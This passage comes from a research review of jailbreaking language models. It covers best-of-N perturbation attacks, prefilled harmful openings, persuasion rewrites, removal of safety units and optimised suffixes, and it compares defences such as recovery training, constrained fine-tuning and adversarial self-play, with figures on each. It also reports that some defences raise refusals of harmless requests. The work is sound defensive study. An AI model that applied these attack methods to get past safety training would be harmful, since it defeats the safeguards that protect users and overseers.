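These experiments compared very different prompts. Biroli instead studied best-of-N attacks, which make small random changes to one request, and tested whether the model's internal state before it responds can predict which changes will work. The test used 60 requests to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 1,000 responses to each variation. A linear probe read the model's state at the last token of the altered prompt and predicted the logarithm of that variation's success rate, after Biroli subtracted the average for the same request so that differences between easy and hard requests could not inflate the result. On requests the probe had not seen in training, it achieved an R² of 0.69, accounting for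 69% of the variance between variations.

Biroli repeated the test on the main runs of five models. Each success rate was estimated from a limited number of responses, so even a perfect probe could not have reached an R² of 1.

| Model | R² of the probe | Highest R² possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before assistant training | 0.40 | 0.61 |
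| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Gemma's figure is low partly because its variations differed little in how well they worked. The Qwen model before assistant training had no trained refusals, yet the probe still predicted part of the variation. The probe must therefore be partly measuring something other than refusal, perhaps how legible the request remains after the random changes.

Biroli also found that the probe had no predictive power at the model's input layer and concluded that the probe does not simply detect the words. That inference is weak because the random changes left the fixed template around the request unchanged. A chat prompt normally ends with template tokens, so the last token would have been identical in every variation at that layer. The gradual rise in R² in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.24 at layer 4 to 0.67 at layer 31 of 36, is better evidence that the signal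 forms as the model processes the request.

An intervention suggests that the probe measures something that affects the outcome. Biroli slightly adjusted the random noise in each variation to move the probe's reading by about one standard deviation. Moving it towards a break raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and moving it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Random adjustments of similar size left the rate near 6%. Granite Guardian judged the responses in this experiment, and most of its flags on this model were false alarms. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the effect was about half as strong but still clear.

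Much of the variation in success therefore comes from how the model represents the request. Refusal training covers some versions of a request well and others poorly. However, adding noise to a model's internal numbers differs from rewording a request, so the result may not fully carry over to paraphrases.

Even a variation that has succeeded once usually fails when resent. Biroli's fit for a typical request on the 3-billion-parameter model implies that a new variation succeeds 4.9% of the time, and that a variation with one success would succeed again about 15% of the time. Hughes and colleagues report a similar figure of about 20% for resending successful prompts.

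Sampling alone can also produce breaks. Nguyen and colleagues broke Llama 2 by repeating unchanged requests at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out.

Their settings make one version of the second premise unlikely. The software sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, so if a single refusal token had a probability above 90% at the start, the model had to begin with it. A one-in-a-thousand accident at the first token therefore cannot explain the successful responses. Either no refusal token was that likely at the start, or the response began with a word that could open both a refusal and an answer, and became an answer after that.

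### Whether anything later stops the response

Most open models seldom stop once someone has supplied the opening of a harmful answer, which supports the third premise. Kwon found, however, that the opening's effect can depend on how the model interprets the request. Nearly every request succeeded with a full-strength affirmative opening, but with a weakened one the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with the rest. The more strongly its internal state represented a request as harmful, the more likely it was to refuse. This relationship was moderate, scoring between 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

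Poor coverage and short reach may therefore make each other worse. A rewording that weakens the harm signal makes a compliant opening more likely and could also make the model less likely to recover afterwards. If so, tests that prefill answers to plain requests overstate how often a model would recover during a real jailbreak.

A model can in principle still refuse after its response has started heading towards compliance. Kwon copied the model's internal state from ordinary refusals into the early part of such responses, and the model refused 74% of the requests in a held-out test. Copying in a random state of the same size restored no refusals. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal signals returned while the model was answering persona prompts and prompts from the iterative attack, but concluded that they came too late to change the response. For requests disguised as code,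 both signals remained weaker, so a later check would have had less to detect.

Biroli's probe is compatible with a role for reach, because a variation's success rate still depends on how often the model finishes the harmful answers it begins. Suppose a rewording raises the chance that the model begins a harmful answer from 1% to 20%. If nothing later stops the model, the attacker has an even chance of a break within about three attempts. If the model recovers from nine in ten of these beginnings, the success rate is 2%, and an even chance takes about 34 attempts.

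The probe would reach the same R² of 0.69 whether the model never recovered or usually did. It predicts logarithms, so recovery at the same rate for every variation lowers them all by the same amount, and subtracting the request's average removes that amount. A quick break depends on both the rewording and the lack of recovery.

Chua and colleagues trained models to link recognition of harm with refusal, either while processing the prompt or during the first 32 tokens of the response. Each version reduced successful attacks about as much as training at both places. This is consistent with the account that a quick break needs both failures, but the full method also trained the models on ordinary refusals. On Llama, refusal examples alone cut the average attack success rate from 43.0% to 15.7%, while the full method cut it to 9.2%. The two versions may therefore owe much of their effect to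 the refusal examples they share.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, offer a broader account of safety training. They start from a model that can already carry out harmful requests. In their view, safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They compare this choice to binary classification.

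Li and Kim tested the idea by adding either refusal words or harmful opening words to a harmful request and measuring how far each addition moved the model's internal state. The state for the request alone was closer to the one with refusal words in safety-trained Llama models, but closer to the one with harmful words in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim describe this evidence as necessary but not enough to prove the hypothesis. It also covers only the first ten tokens of a response, so it cannot show how far into a response a refusal would hold.

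Their other experiment tested how few parts of the model refusal depends on by removing the 1.3% of computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat most closely tied to safety. Without the standard system prompt (the instructions that normally precede a conversation), the attack success rate rose from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama 3 8B, removing 1.4% of units raised the success rate from 29% to 93%. These safeguards are concentrated in a few units and easy to damage, but someone who can only send prompts cannot remove those units.

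Li and Kim infer from jailbreaks that current training can keep a model on the safe path for only a limited number of tokens, but their hypothesis does not require this. A classifier can fail because it misclassifies a disguised request at the outset (poor coverage) or because it runs only once (short reach). A jailbreak prompt could exploit either. In a later paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they trace the weakness to training that relies on models learning this classification implicitly.

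### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Safety training that affects only the first words of a response, training that misses some wordings, and sampling noise would each produce a different pattern if it were the only cause of quick breaks. A model whose training only missed some wordings would reliably answer those and refuse the rest. If sampling noise were the only cause, every wording would have the same small chance of getting through, and the model could still start refusing later in its response.

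| Test | Short reach | Patchy coverage | Sampling noise | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill a harmful opening after a plain request | Model finishes the answer | Model breaks off | Model usually breaks off | Yes: most open models often finish |
| Repeat an identical prompt | A break whenever the opening complies | Same result nearly every time | As many breaks as with varied prompts | Yes: some breaks, but fewer than with varied prompts |
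| Change the temperature | Extra breaks begin at the opening | Breaks remain at temperature zero | Breaks nearly vanish at zero | Partly: both patterns occur, but not where breaks begin |
| Use persuasion | No gain unless it changes the opening | Large gains, uneven across topics | No gain over equal repetition | Partly: large, uneven gains, but few equal comparisons |

Only prefilling directly tests whether refusals are confined to the first words. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, randomly varying a prompt jailbroke several times as many requests as resending identical copies did, which is evidence against sampling noise as the whole explanation for quick breaks.

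Temperature affects some breaks much more than others. In the earlier experiment with a fixed encoding, most breaks on the undefended Llama model still worked at temperature zero, but most breaks under the self-assessment defence did not. In Biroli's intervention experiment, the success rate without any adjustment rose from 3.1% at temperature 0.5 to 5.6% at 1 and 9.8% at 1.5. Tripling the temperature had about the same effect as moving the probe's reading by one standard deviation.

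Biroli's barrier model explains why raising the temperature increases jailbreak success only up to a limit. A higher temperature lowers only the part of the barrier that differs between variations. The part that every variation shares, α, stays the same, so a variation's success rate cannot exceed e^(−α), or about 16% for a typical request on the 3-billion-parameter model. At new temperatures, this model's error in predicting success rates was roughly a quarter, or less, of the error of a version in which temperature affected the whole barrier. Neither version identifies the token at which a response turned harmful, so the fit cannot show whether the extra jailbreaks at higher temperatures began in the first words.

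Repetition does not easily explain the gains from persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues tried five persuasive rewordings of each request but sent the plain request only once in their main benchmark.

| Model | Plain request, one response | Persuasion, five responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 24% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 36% |

If one response succeeds on 24% of requests, five independent responses can succeed on at most 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%, and on fewer if some requests are harder than others. But persuasion succeeded on every request to Vicuna. For Qwen3, repetition alone could reach 36% only if single responses succeeded at least 8.5% of the time. The chance of seeing no successes in 50 requests would then be about 1%. The result for Llama 2 is less clear, because the same calculation gives a chance of up to 8%. These comparisons assume that the judge was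 equally accurate on plain and persuasive prompts.

Ordinary refusal training can also close much of this gap. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, it cut the success rate of persuasion from 65.5% to 3.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72.8% to 27.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. The refusals in the training examples began at the first word, and nothing taught the models to recover from a harmful opening, so the drop more likely came from better coverage. The models also became more cautious in general. On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.9% to 23.9%. The improvement in coverage was uneven, since the success rate for requests disguised as code rose from 35.0% to 45.5%.

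Another experiment could measure how coverage and reach interact. Testers would prefill the same harmful opening after a plain request and after a persuasive rewording of it. If recovery does not depend on how the model interprets the request, the model would finish the harmful answer equally often in both cases. If it finished more often after the rewording, persuasion would be weakening later recovery as well as changing the opening.

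## Training refusals to hold later in a response

If jailbreaks succeed quickly because nothing stops a harmful answer once it has begun, training a model to stop partway through should force attackers to make more attempts. Suppose retraining makes the model finish only a tenth as many of the harmful answers it begins and changes nothing else. The probability that a single attempt succeeds then falls tenfold for every request, which stretches the effort curve along its attempts axis by a factor of about ten.

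Researchers have tried several ways to extend safety training to later parts of a response, and one method that deliberately keeps the safety decision near the start. They tested these methods mostly by prefilling harmful answers, and less often with attacks that repeat or rewrite a prompt.

| Remedy | Repeated attempts | Iterative attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Apparently 49 per request | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
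| Penalty on the base model's preferences | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Recovery from the worst position | Not in the main results | Yes | Not in the main results |
| Staged preference training | No | Yes, ten rounds | Almost unchanged |
| Written decision before the reply | 12 per request | No, only prepared conversations | Rose sharply |

### Recovery examples

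Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. During training, the model reads the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and the training raises the probability of the refusal that follows. The text switches from one to the other without warning. The training minimises

0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

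where E is an average over examples. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model does not learn to write them. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ and the model's own earlier answers y′, to keep its ordinary behaviour the same. Half the time k is zero, which gives a normal refusal from the first word. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had its safety training.

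| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last two rows come closest to measuring an attacker's effort. The researchers left each request unchanged, sampled responses at many temperatures and other sampling settings, and kept the most harmful response. They list 49 settings, so each figure is apparently the attack success rate within 49 attempts (ASR@49), which gives one point on the effort curve before the retraining and one after it.

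Those two points allow a rough check on whether the retraining did anything besides make refusals hold later in a response. Prefilled openings led to harmful answers 13 to 18 times less often after the retraining. If the model still began harmful answers as often as before but finished only one in 18 of those it used to finish, at least one in 18 of the requests that used to produce harmful answers would still do so. That minimum is about 3% for HEx-PHI, which is compatible with the measured 11.3%. For MaliciousInstruct the minimum is 4.7%, well above the measured 1.0%. Unless recovery is much easier on MaliciousInstruct, the model must also have begun fewer harmful answers. The normal refusals in the training examples could well have caused this, since Chua and colleagues found that such examples alone can sharply reduce successful attacks.

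Qi and colleagues optimised new suffixes against the retrained model, and the suffix attack's success rate fell much less than that of prefilling. They still optimised the suffixes only to produce an agreeable opening, and they acknowledge that attacks designed around their defence might do better.

The scoring may also overstate the benefit of recovery training. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Recovery training encourages responses that supply some harmful material and then refuse, and these might score below 5 and count as safe. Judges who count partial answers as harmful, as the reviewers in the original best-of-N experiment did, might find a smaller improvement.

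The retraining had little effect on the model's general ability. Its win rate on a test of ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and five other ability scores changed by at most 1.3 points. These tests might not show whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Protecting the opening tokens

Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse approach. If safety depends on the first few tokens, then protecting those tokens during later training should protect the refusals. Their loss for fine-tuning a safety-trained model is

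−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log[π_new(yₜ | x, y_<t) / π_old(yₜ | x, y_<t)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π_old is the model before fine-tuning and π_new is the model during it. The constant βₜ sets how firmly the loss holds position t in place. It is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

The gradient shows how this works. If fine-tuning has multiplied a token's probability by ρ, the loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for that token by

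2 / (1 + ρ^βₜ).

At the start ρ is 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token becomes ten times as likely, the factor is 0.48 if it is the first token, 0.02 if it is one of the second to fifth, and 0.89 if it comes later. The fine-tuning data can therefore still change most of the response, but soon stops changing the opening.

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were as follows.

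| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary loss | Attack success, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% |

Success rates on a Gemma model were similarly low. The constrained models did nearly as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones on three harmless tasks, except that Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on maths problems.

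The constrained loss makes refusals more durable under fine-tuning, but nothing in it makes them hold later in a response. The model trained on recovery examples did have refusals that held later, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo them. The two properties evidently need separate remedies. The constrained loss also helps only when a company runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because anyone who has the weights can choose a different loss. None of the three datasets was designed to get around the constraint.

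### Correcting the later tokens

Bach and colleagues tried to finish the learning that they believe safety training leaves incomplete at later positions. Their method minimises

KL(student, teacher) + α · λ · Σ_{v∈M} z_v².

The first term trains the model to imitate a teacher whose token scores are 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the base model. This increases the difference between the two models' scores by a fifth. The model imitates the teacher on maths problems, which mainly preserves its abilities. The second term is a penalty applied to 330 harmful answers. M is the set of 100 tokens that the base model favours most compared with the safety-trained model, and z_v is the score the model gives to token v. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α increases the penalty where the base model favours more of the vocabulary.

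Because the penalty squares the score, training pushes negative scores up towards zero as well as positive scores down, which does not quite match the penalty's purpose. The method still made models much more resistant to prefilling.

| Model | Prefilling success before | Prefilling success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
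| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama 2, recovery examples did about as well as the new method, with a prefilling success rate of 0.8%. Suffix attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time before either remedy, 0.4% after the new method and 1.6% after recovery examples. The standard deviation of the 51.0% figure was 42.9 points, so the test could not show which remedy worked better.

After the training, 321 of Qwen3's 384 prefilled responses were safe, up from 15, and 196 of the safe ones discussed safety explicitly, up from 9. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that the training improved the model's deliberation. The result suggests that the model did more than insert a stock refusal phrase, but it is weak evidence of how many attempts an attacker would need.

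Lyu and colleagues came closer to isolating reach. Since they had found that a harmful passage can redirect a response even in the middle of a refusal, they trained the model to recover from the places where it was weakest. For each example, they inserted the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random points in a refusal. They then chose the point with the highest value of

Φ = H − R,

where H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer, and R is the same quantity for the likeliest of four short refusals. If the model gives the harmful continuation a typical probability of 0.6 per token and the refusal 0.1, Φ is log 6, or about 1.8. If it gives both 0.3, Φ is zero, and the first point is the better one to train on. The training then minimises

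−log π(r | x, r_≤i, h_≤50),

where i is the chosen point, and gives equal weight to a set of harmless instructions.

The researchers compared this training with two simpler kinds that used the same harmful requests and refusals, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One taught the model ordinary refusals from the first word, and the other taught it to recover from a 50-token harmful opening. The table gives the share of harmful responses when the researchers placed a harmful passage at the start of a response or inside a refusal.

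| Training | 25 tokens at start | 100 tokens at start | 25 tokens inside refusal | 100 tokens inside refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from an opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

These results are the best evidence that recovery training makes refusals hold later in a response, and that additional refusal training alone does not. Recovery worked best at positions similar to those used in training. It was weaker when a harmful opening ran longer than the 50 tokens used in training, and training a model to recover at the start of a response helped less when it had to recover inside a refusal. The pattern mostly held for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, although on Gemma the worst-position method was less effective against harmful openings than the simpler recovery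 training.

Lyu and colleagues also tested attacks that change only the prompt, using 200 HarmBench requests. Training the original model on worst positions reduced the success rate from 7.5% to 1.0% for a simple iterative attack, from 5.5% to 1.0% for tree search and from 34.5% to 2.5% for an optimised suffix. The first two attacks adapt to the target's replies, but neither was designed to exploit the new training.

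These reductions, by factors of about 5 to 14, are similar in size to the 4- to 12-fold improvement over ordinary refusal training against harmful openings, so they could come from refusals holding later in a response. The training never directly rewarded a refusal at the first token, because some of the response always came before the point where the model had to recover. However, changing the model's parameters can affect every position, so the model may also have begun fewer harmful answers. The iterative attacks broke only 15 and 11 requests on the original model and 2 each on the retrained one. Running them on the version trained on ordinary refusals would show how much of the reduction came from additional safety training of any kind.

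### Staged preference training

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports the largest measured change late in the response, but the method changed much else besides reach. It starts from the standard DPO loss,

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]),

where y⁺ is a safe response, y⁻ is an unsafe one and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The training gives the safe response more of an advantage over the unsafe one than it had under the reference model.

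The researchers ordered the examples by difficulty. They had the untrained model answer each prompt and counted an example as easy if the answer was more similar to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training then went through three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, the share of examples in use grew with the square root of the time elapsed, so a quarter of the way through, training used the easiest half of that stage's examples.

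After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference for the next. The DPO gradient shrinks once the model has moved far from its reference in the desired direction, and resetting the reference restores the gradient. The measured gap between safe and unsafe responses jumped at the start of each new stage.

Suppression at a token is the logarithm of its probability before training minus the logarithm of its probability afterwards. At positions 20 to 100, suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, so standard DPO typically made the tokens of unsafe responses 27 times less likely, and the staged version about 8,000 times. Suppression rose by a factor of 2.7 at these positions and roughly tripled in total across all positions, so the staged method strengthened the effect of training throughout the response rather than shifting it towards the end.

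Suppressing one harmful text also doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model can continue with different harmful words. Despite the 27-fold reduction, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters still gave harmful responses 34% to 60% of the time on average after standard DPO, when 20 tokens were prefilled.

| Test | Harmful, standard DPO | Harmful, staged version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 23.5% | 9.9% |
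| 20 prefilled tokens | 45.3% | 22.6% |
| Optimised suffix | 23.9% | 8.8% |
| All five attacks | 37.4% | 20.9% |

The staged training cut harmful responses by 58% on plain requests, where the attacker supplied none of the response, and by half under prefilling. If it worked mainly by making refusals hold later in a response, it should have helped most against prefilling. The results could be explained more easily if the training taught the model to refuse more kinds of harmful requests. For types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training examples, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, so the training generalised to topics it had barely included.

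The attacks were more adaptive than in most of these studies. The researchers optimised the suffixes on a different version of each model, but ran three other attacks directly against every retrained model, with only 40 requests per attack. One of the three rewrote each request over ten rounds. Its success rate fell on all three models, though on Llama 3 8B the difference was within one standard deviation.

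The training had very little effect on needless refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3% on Llama, stayed at zero on Qwen3 and fell from 1.6% to 1.1% on Yi. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by up to 3 points. All the attack tests used models from which other people had removed the original refusals. A company's model that already refuses nearly all plain harmful requests has less to gain, and its results against iterative attacks might differ.

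### Keeping the decision early

*ShallowDefend* proposes the opposite. If the first part of a response determines the rest, a developer can use that part for an explicit decision instead of a stock refusal phrase. In each turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply.

The label is ordinary text, so a simple rule can check it. The researchers built the training conversations from requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if it wrote a reply and its label in the final turn was correct, and 0 otherwise. A second version used a classifier to judge the reply and allowed the model to redirect the user to something safe.

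These results are for the rule-based version. The safety figures are averages over five sets of conversations that build up to a harmful request.

| Model | Version | Safe responses | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | After training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
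| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Instructions only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | After training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The safety gains are large, but both trained models refused more than half of the requests in XSB, another test of needless refusals. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious. The trained models were also weaker against conversations written by human attackers, where 58.5% of Llama's responses and 75.2% of Qwen3's were safe.

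Several experiments confirm that the decision affects the reply. When the researchers replaced the label with REFUSE, even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they used COMPLY instead, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies, so training had evidently changed more than the choice of label. Removing the decision line but keeping the assessment did more damage than any other change they tried.

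They then tested whether the decision to refuse still held later in a response by writing REFUSE and prefilling the start of a harmful reply after it. Training helped Llama considerably, though the protection declined as the prefilled text grew longer. It helped Qwen3 very little on this test, but raised its share of safe responses from 71.8% to 93.4% on conversations without prefilling. Training can therefore make a model much harder to jailbreak through prompts alone, even when its decision to refuse has little effect once a harmful reply has begun.

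That conclusion applies to attackers who do not adapt. The researchers replayed conversations prepared in advance, and two of the five test sets used the same kinds of attack as the training. They also sampled 12 responses to each of 104 plain requests, using different sampling settings. At most 9% of requests broke in any version, and the trained models almost never switched their label to COMPLY. Plain requests were already difficult to break before training, so this result is weak evidence about best-of-N attacks. An iterative attacker might also learn to write requests that the model assesses as harmless.

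### The missing effort curves

None of these five studies reports ASR@N curves before and after extending reach alone. Short reach probably contributes to some quick breaks, because recovery training helps models stop partway through and attacks succeed less often afterwards. But the same training may also have changed how often the models began harmful answers. The results for staged training and for Qwen3 in *ShallowDefend* show that attack success can fall substantially without any special improvement late in the response.

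The missing experiment could start with the three kinds of training that Lyu and colleagues compared. Testers could run a best-of-N attack on a model trained each way, using the same requests and variations, and record separately how often it began a harmful answer and how often it finished one. If recovery training changed only how far into a response refusals hold, the model would begin harmful answers as often as the original does, and the number of attempts needed would grow by the same factor as the drop in finished answers. A smaller increase than the prefilling results predict would suggest that models recover less often when an attacker has disguised the request.

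The judge would need to read whole responses and count any harmful material that came before a late refusal. The testers would also need to make more attempts on the retrained models, in proportion to how much recovery training had reduced the chance of a model finishing a harmful response.

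## Training against attacks that succeed in the first steps

More than half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step, so a developer could collect the prompts that work within a step or two and train the model to refuse them. This would be a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks that worked. It is meant to improve coverage, whereas recovery examples teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

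Franco implies this remedy without proposing it, writing that targeted data could address each model's weak categories but mainly advising defenders to monitor the context of whole conversations. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) come closest to carrying out the idea. They collect rewritten requests that succeed in a single try and train the model to refuse them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for a deployed browser agent. OpenAI trains the agent against an automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. These attacks are instructions hidden in web pages and emails, not harmful requests from the user. OpenAI publishes no success rates. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers adversarial training of Google's models against the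 same kind of attack.

Quick successes are also easier to collect. In the earlier two-group example, 5% of requests had a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt and 95% had a 0.1% chance. An attacker therefore needs an average of two attempts per successful prompt on an easy request and 1,000 on a hard one. Collecting 800 successful prompts, about as many as Markasserithodi and colleagues used, would take around 1,600 attempts on the easy requests and 800,000 on the hard ones.

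### What hardening the easy requests would achieve

The table shows the share of requests broken in the two-group example, before and after three kinds of retraining.

| Attempts | No retraining | Easy p cut from 0.5 to 0.05 | Easy p cut from 0.5 to 0.001 | Hard p cut from 0.001 to 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 14.0% | 14.0% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
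| 1,000 | 65% | 65% | 63% | 42% |

Making the easy requests as hard to jailbreak as the rest cuts success at the first attempt by a factor of 26, but barely reduces success over 1,000 attempts. Halving p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for the hard requests mainly reduces success over many attempts. The two changes reduce success equally at about 100 attempts, so the better choice depends on how persistent the attackers are.

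A partial fix helps less against repeated attempts than against the first. If training cuts p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.05 for the easy requests, attackers will still succeed on more than 99% of those requests within 100 attempts. The training methods described below often reduce attack success less than tenfold.

Biroli extends the point from two groups to a continuous range of difficulty. For a given average barrier, a wider spread across requests makes a model weaker against attackers who make few attempts and safer against those who make many. The next table uses an average barrier of 4.40, the fitted value for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after training, and compares that model's spread with the narrower spread of the 3-billion-parameter version.

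| Attempts | Broken, spread of 1.76 | Broken, spread of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 24% | 13% |
| 100 | 63% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 99.8% |

Training that raised the lowest barriers without lowering any others could not help an attacker at any number of attempts, so the easy requests need not be left alone. Narrowing the spread around a fixed average, however, lowers the high barriers as well as raising the low ones. A developer faces this trade-off when it has a limited amount of training to distribute, or when hardening some requests makes others easier. Biroli's model leaves out iterative attacks, the kind that produced the early successes in Franco's study.

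### Training on rewrites that worked

Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores. One measured how specific and convincing Llama 3.1 8B's answer to the rewrite was, and the other measured how well that answer served the original request. Because the scores were multiplied, a rewrite that got an answer by dropping the harmful part received no reward.

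They then used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama model on about 800 successful rewrites and 800 plain harmful requests. Training on the easiest prompts was difficult because the method learns by comparing several sampled responses to each prompt, and the model complied with nearly every successful rewrite, so there was seldom a refusal to reward. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the rewrites.

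The researchers then sampled more responses at a high temperature, kept the best refusals and trained the model to imitate them, mixing in ordinary harmless requests. When the model produced no refusal, another model wrote one.

The tests used five attacks that had supplied none of the training prompts. The score for harmful content, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every refusal as zero, fell by 43.2% on average. It fell most for tree search, persuasion and an attack based on a genetic algorithm, and by only 20% to 28% for the simpler iterative attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to the iterative attack's use of the model's refusals to improve its prompts. That can't be the whole reason, because tree search uses the model's replies too. On one of the two benchmarks, the score for requests translated into less common languages rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

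### Training attackers and defenders together

A fixed set of prompts stops being useful for training once the model refuses them all. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between attacking and defending, so that the attacks changed as the defence improved. The attacker rewrote both harmful and harmless requests. The defender lost points for giving harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests.

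An attacker trained against a model that never changed came to use a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while under joint training no tactic exceeded 30%. A developer who attacks a frozen model and collects the attacks that succeed fastest could therefore end up with hundreds that use the same tactic.

Training a defender on a fixed set of attacks also worked less well than joint training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model originally gave harmful responses to adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection 74.2% of the time. The rate fell to 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and to 37.2% after joint training.

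Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reached an equilibrium, the reward model would judge the defender's response to every prompt to be safe. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The 37.2% shows how far from equilibrium the actual training stopped.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained two separate models at the same time. They then ran established attacks directly against the retrained defender, the original model, and a version trained with Liu and colleagues' method. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless WildJailbreak requests.

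| Model | Training | Simpler iterative attack | Tree search | Optimised suffix | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | One model, both roles | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Separate models | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One model, both roles | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
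| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate models | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

The results for separate models are the strongest evidence that training on single rewritten prompts can also protect against multi-step attacks. The training attacker wrote each prompt without seeing the defender's earlier replies, yet success rates for the two iterative attacks fell by factors of about four to six. The method had no special advantage against optimised suffixes, which are usually unreadable strings, whereas Paulus and colleagues had trained only on natural language.

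Much of the gain occurred even when the attacker did not improve. In one version, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker to write prompts in the right format but not to get better at jailbreaking. Qwen's rate of harmful responses on adversarial WildJailbreak prompts still fell from 69.6% to 16.6%, compared with a fall to 8.5% when the attacker also improved. This result is encouraging for the simpler proposal, although even this attacker kept writing new prompts throughout training.

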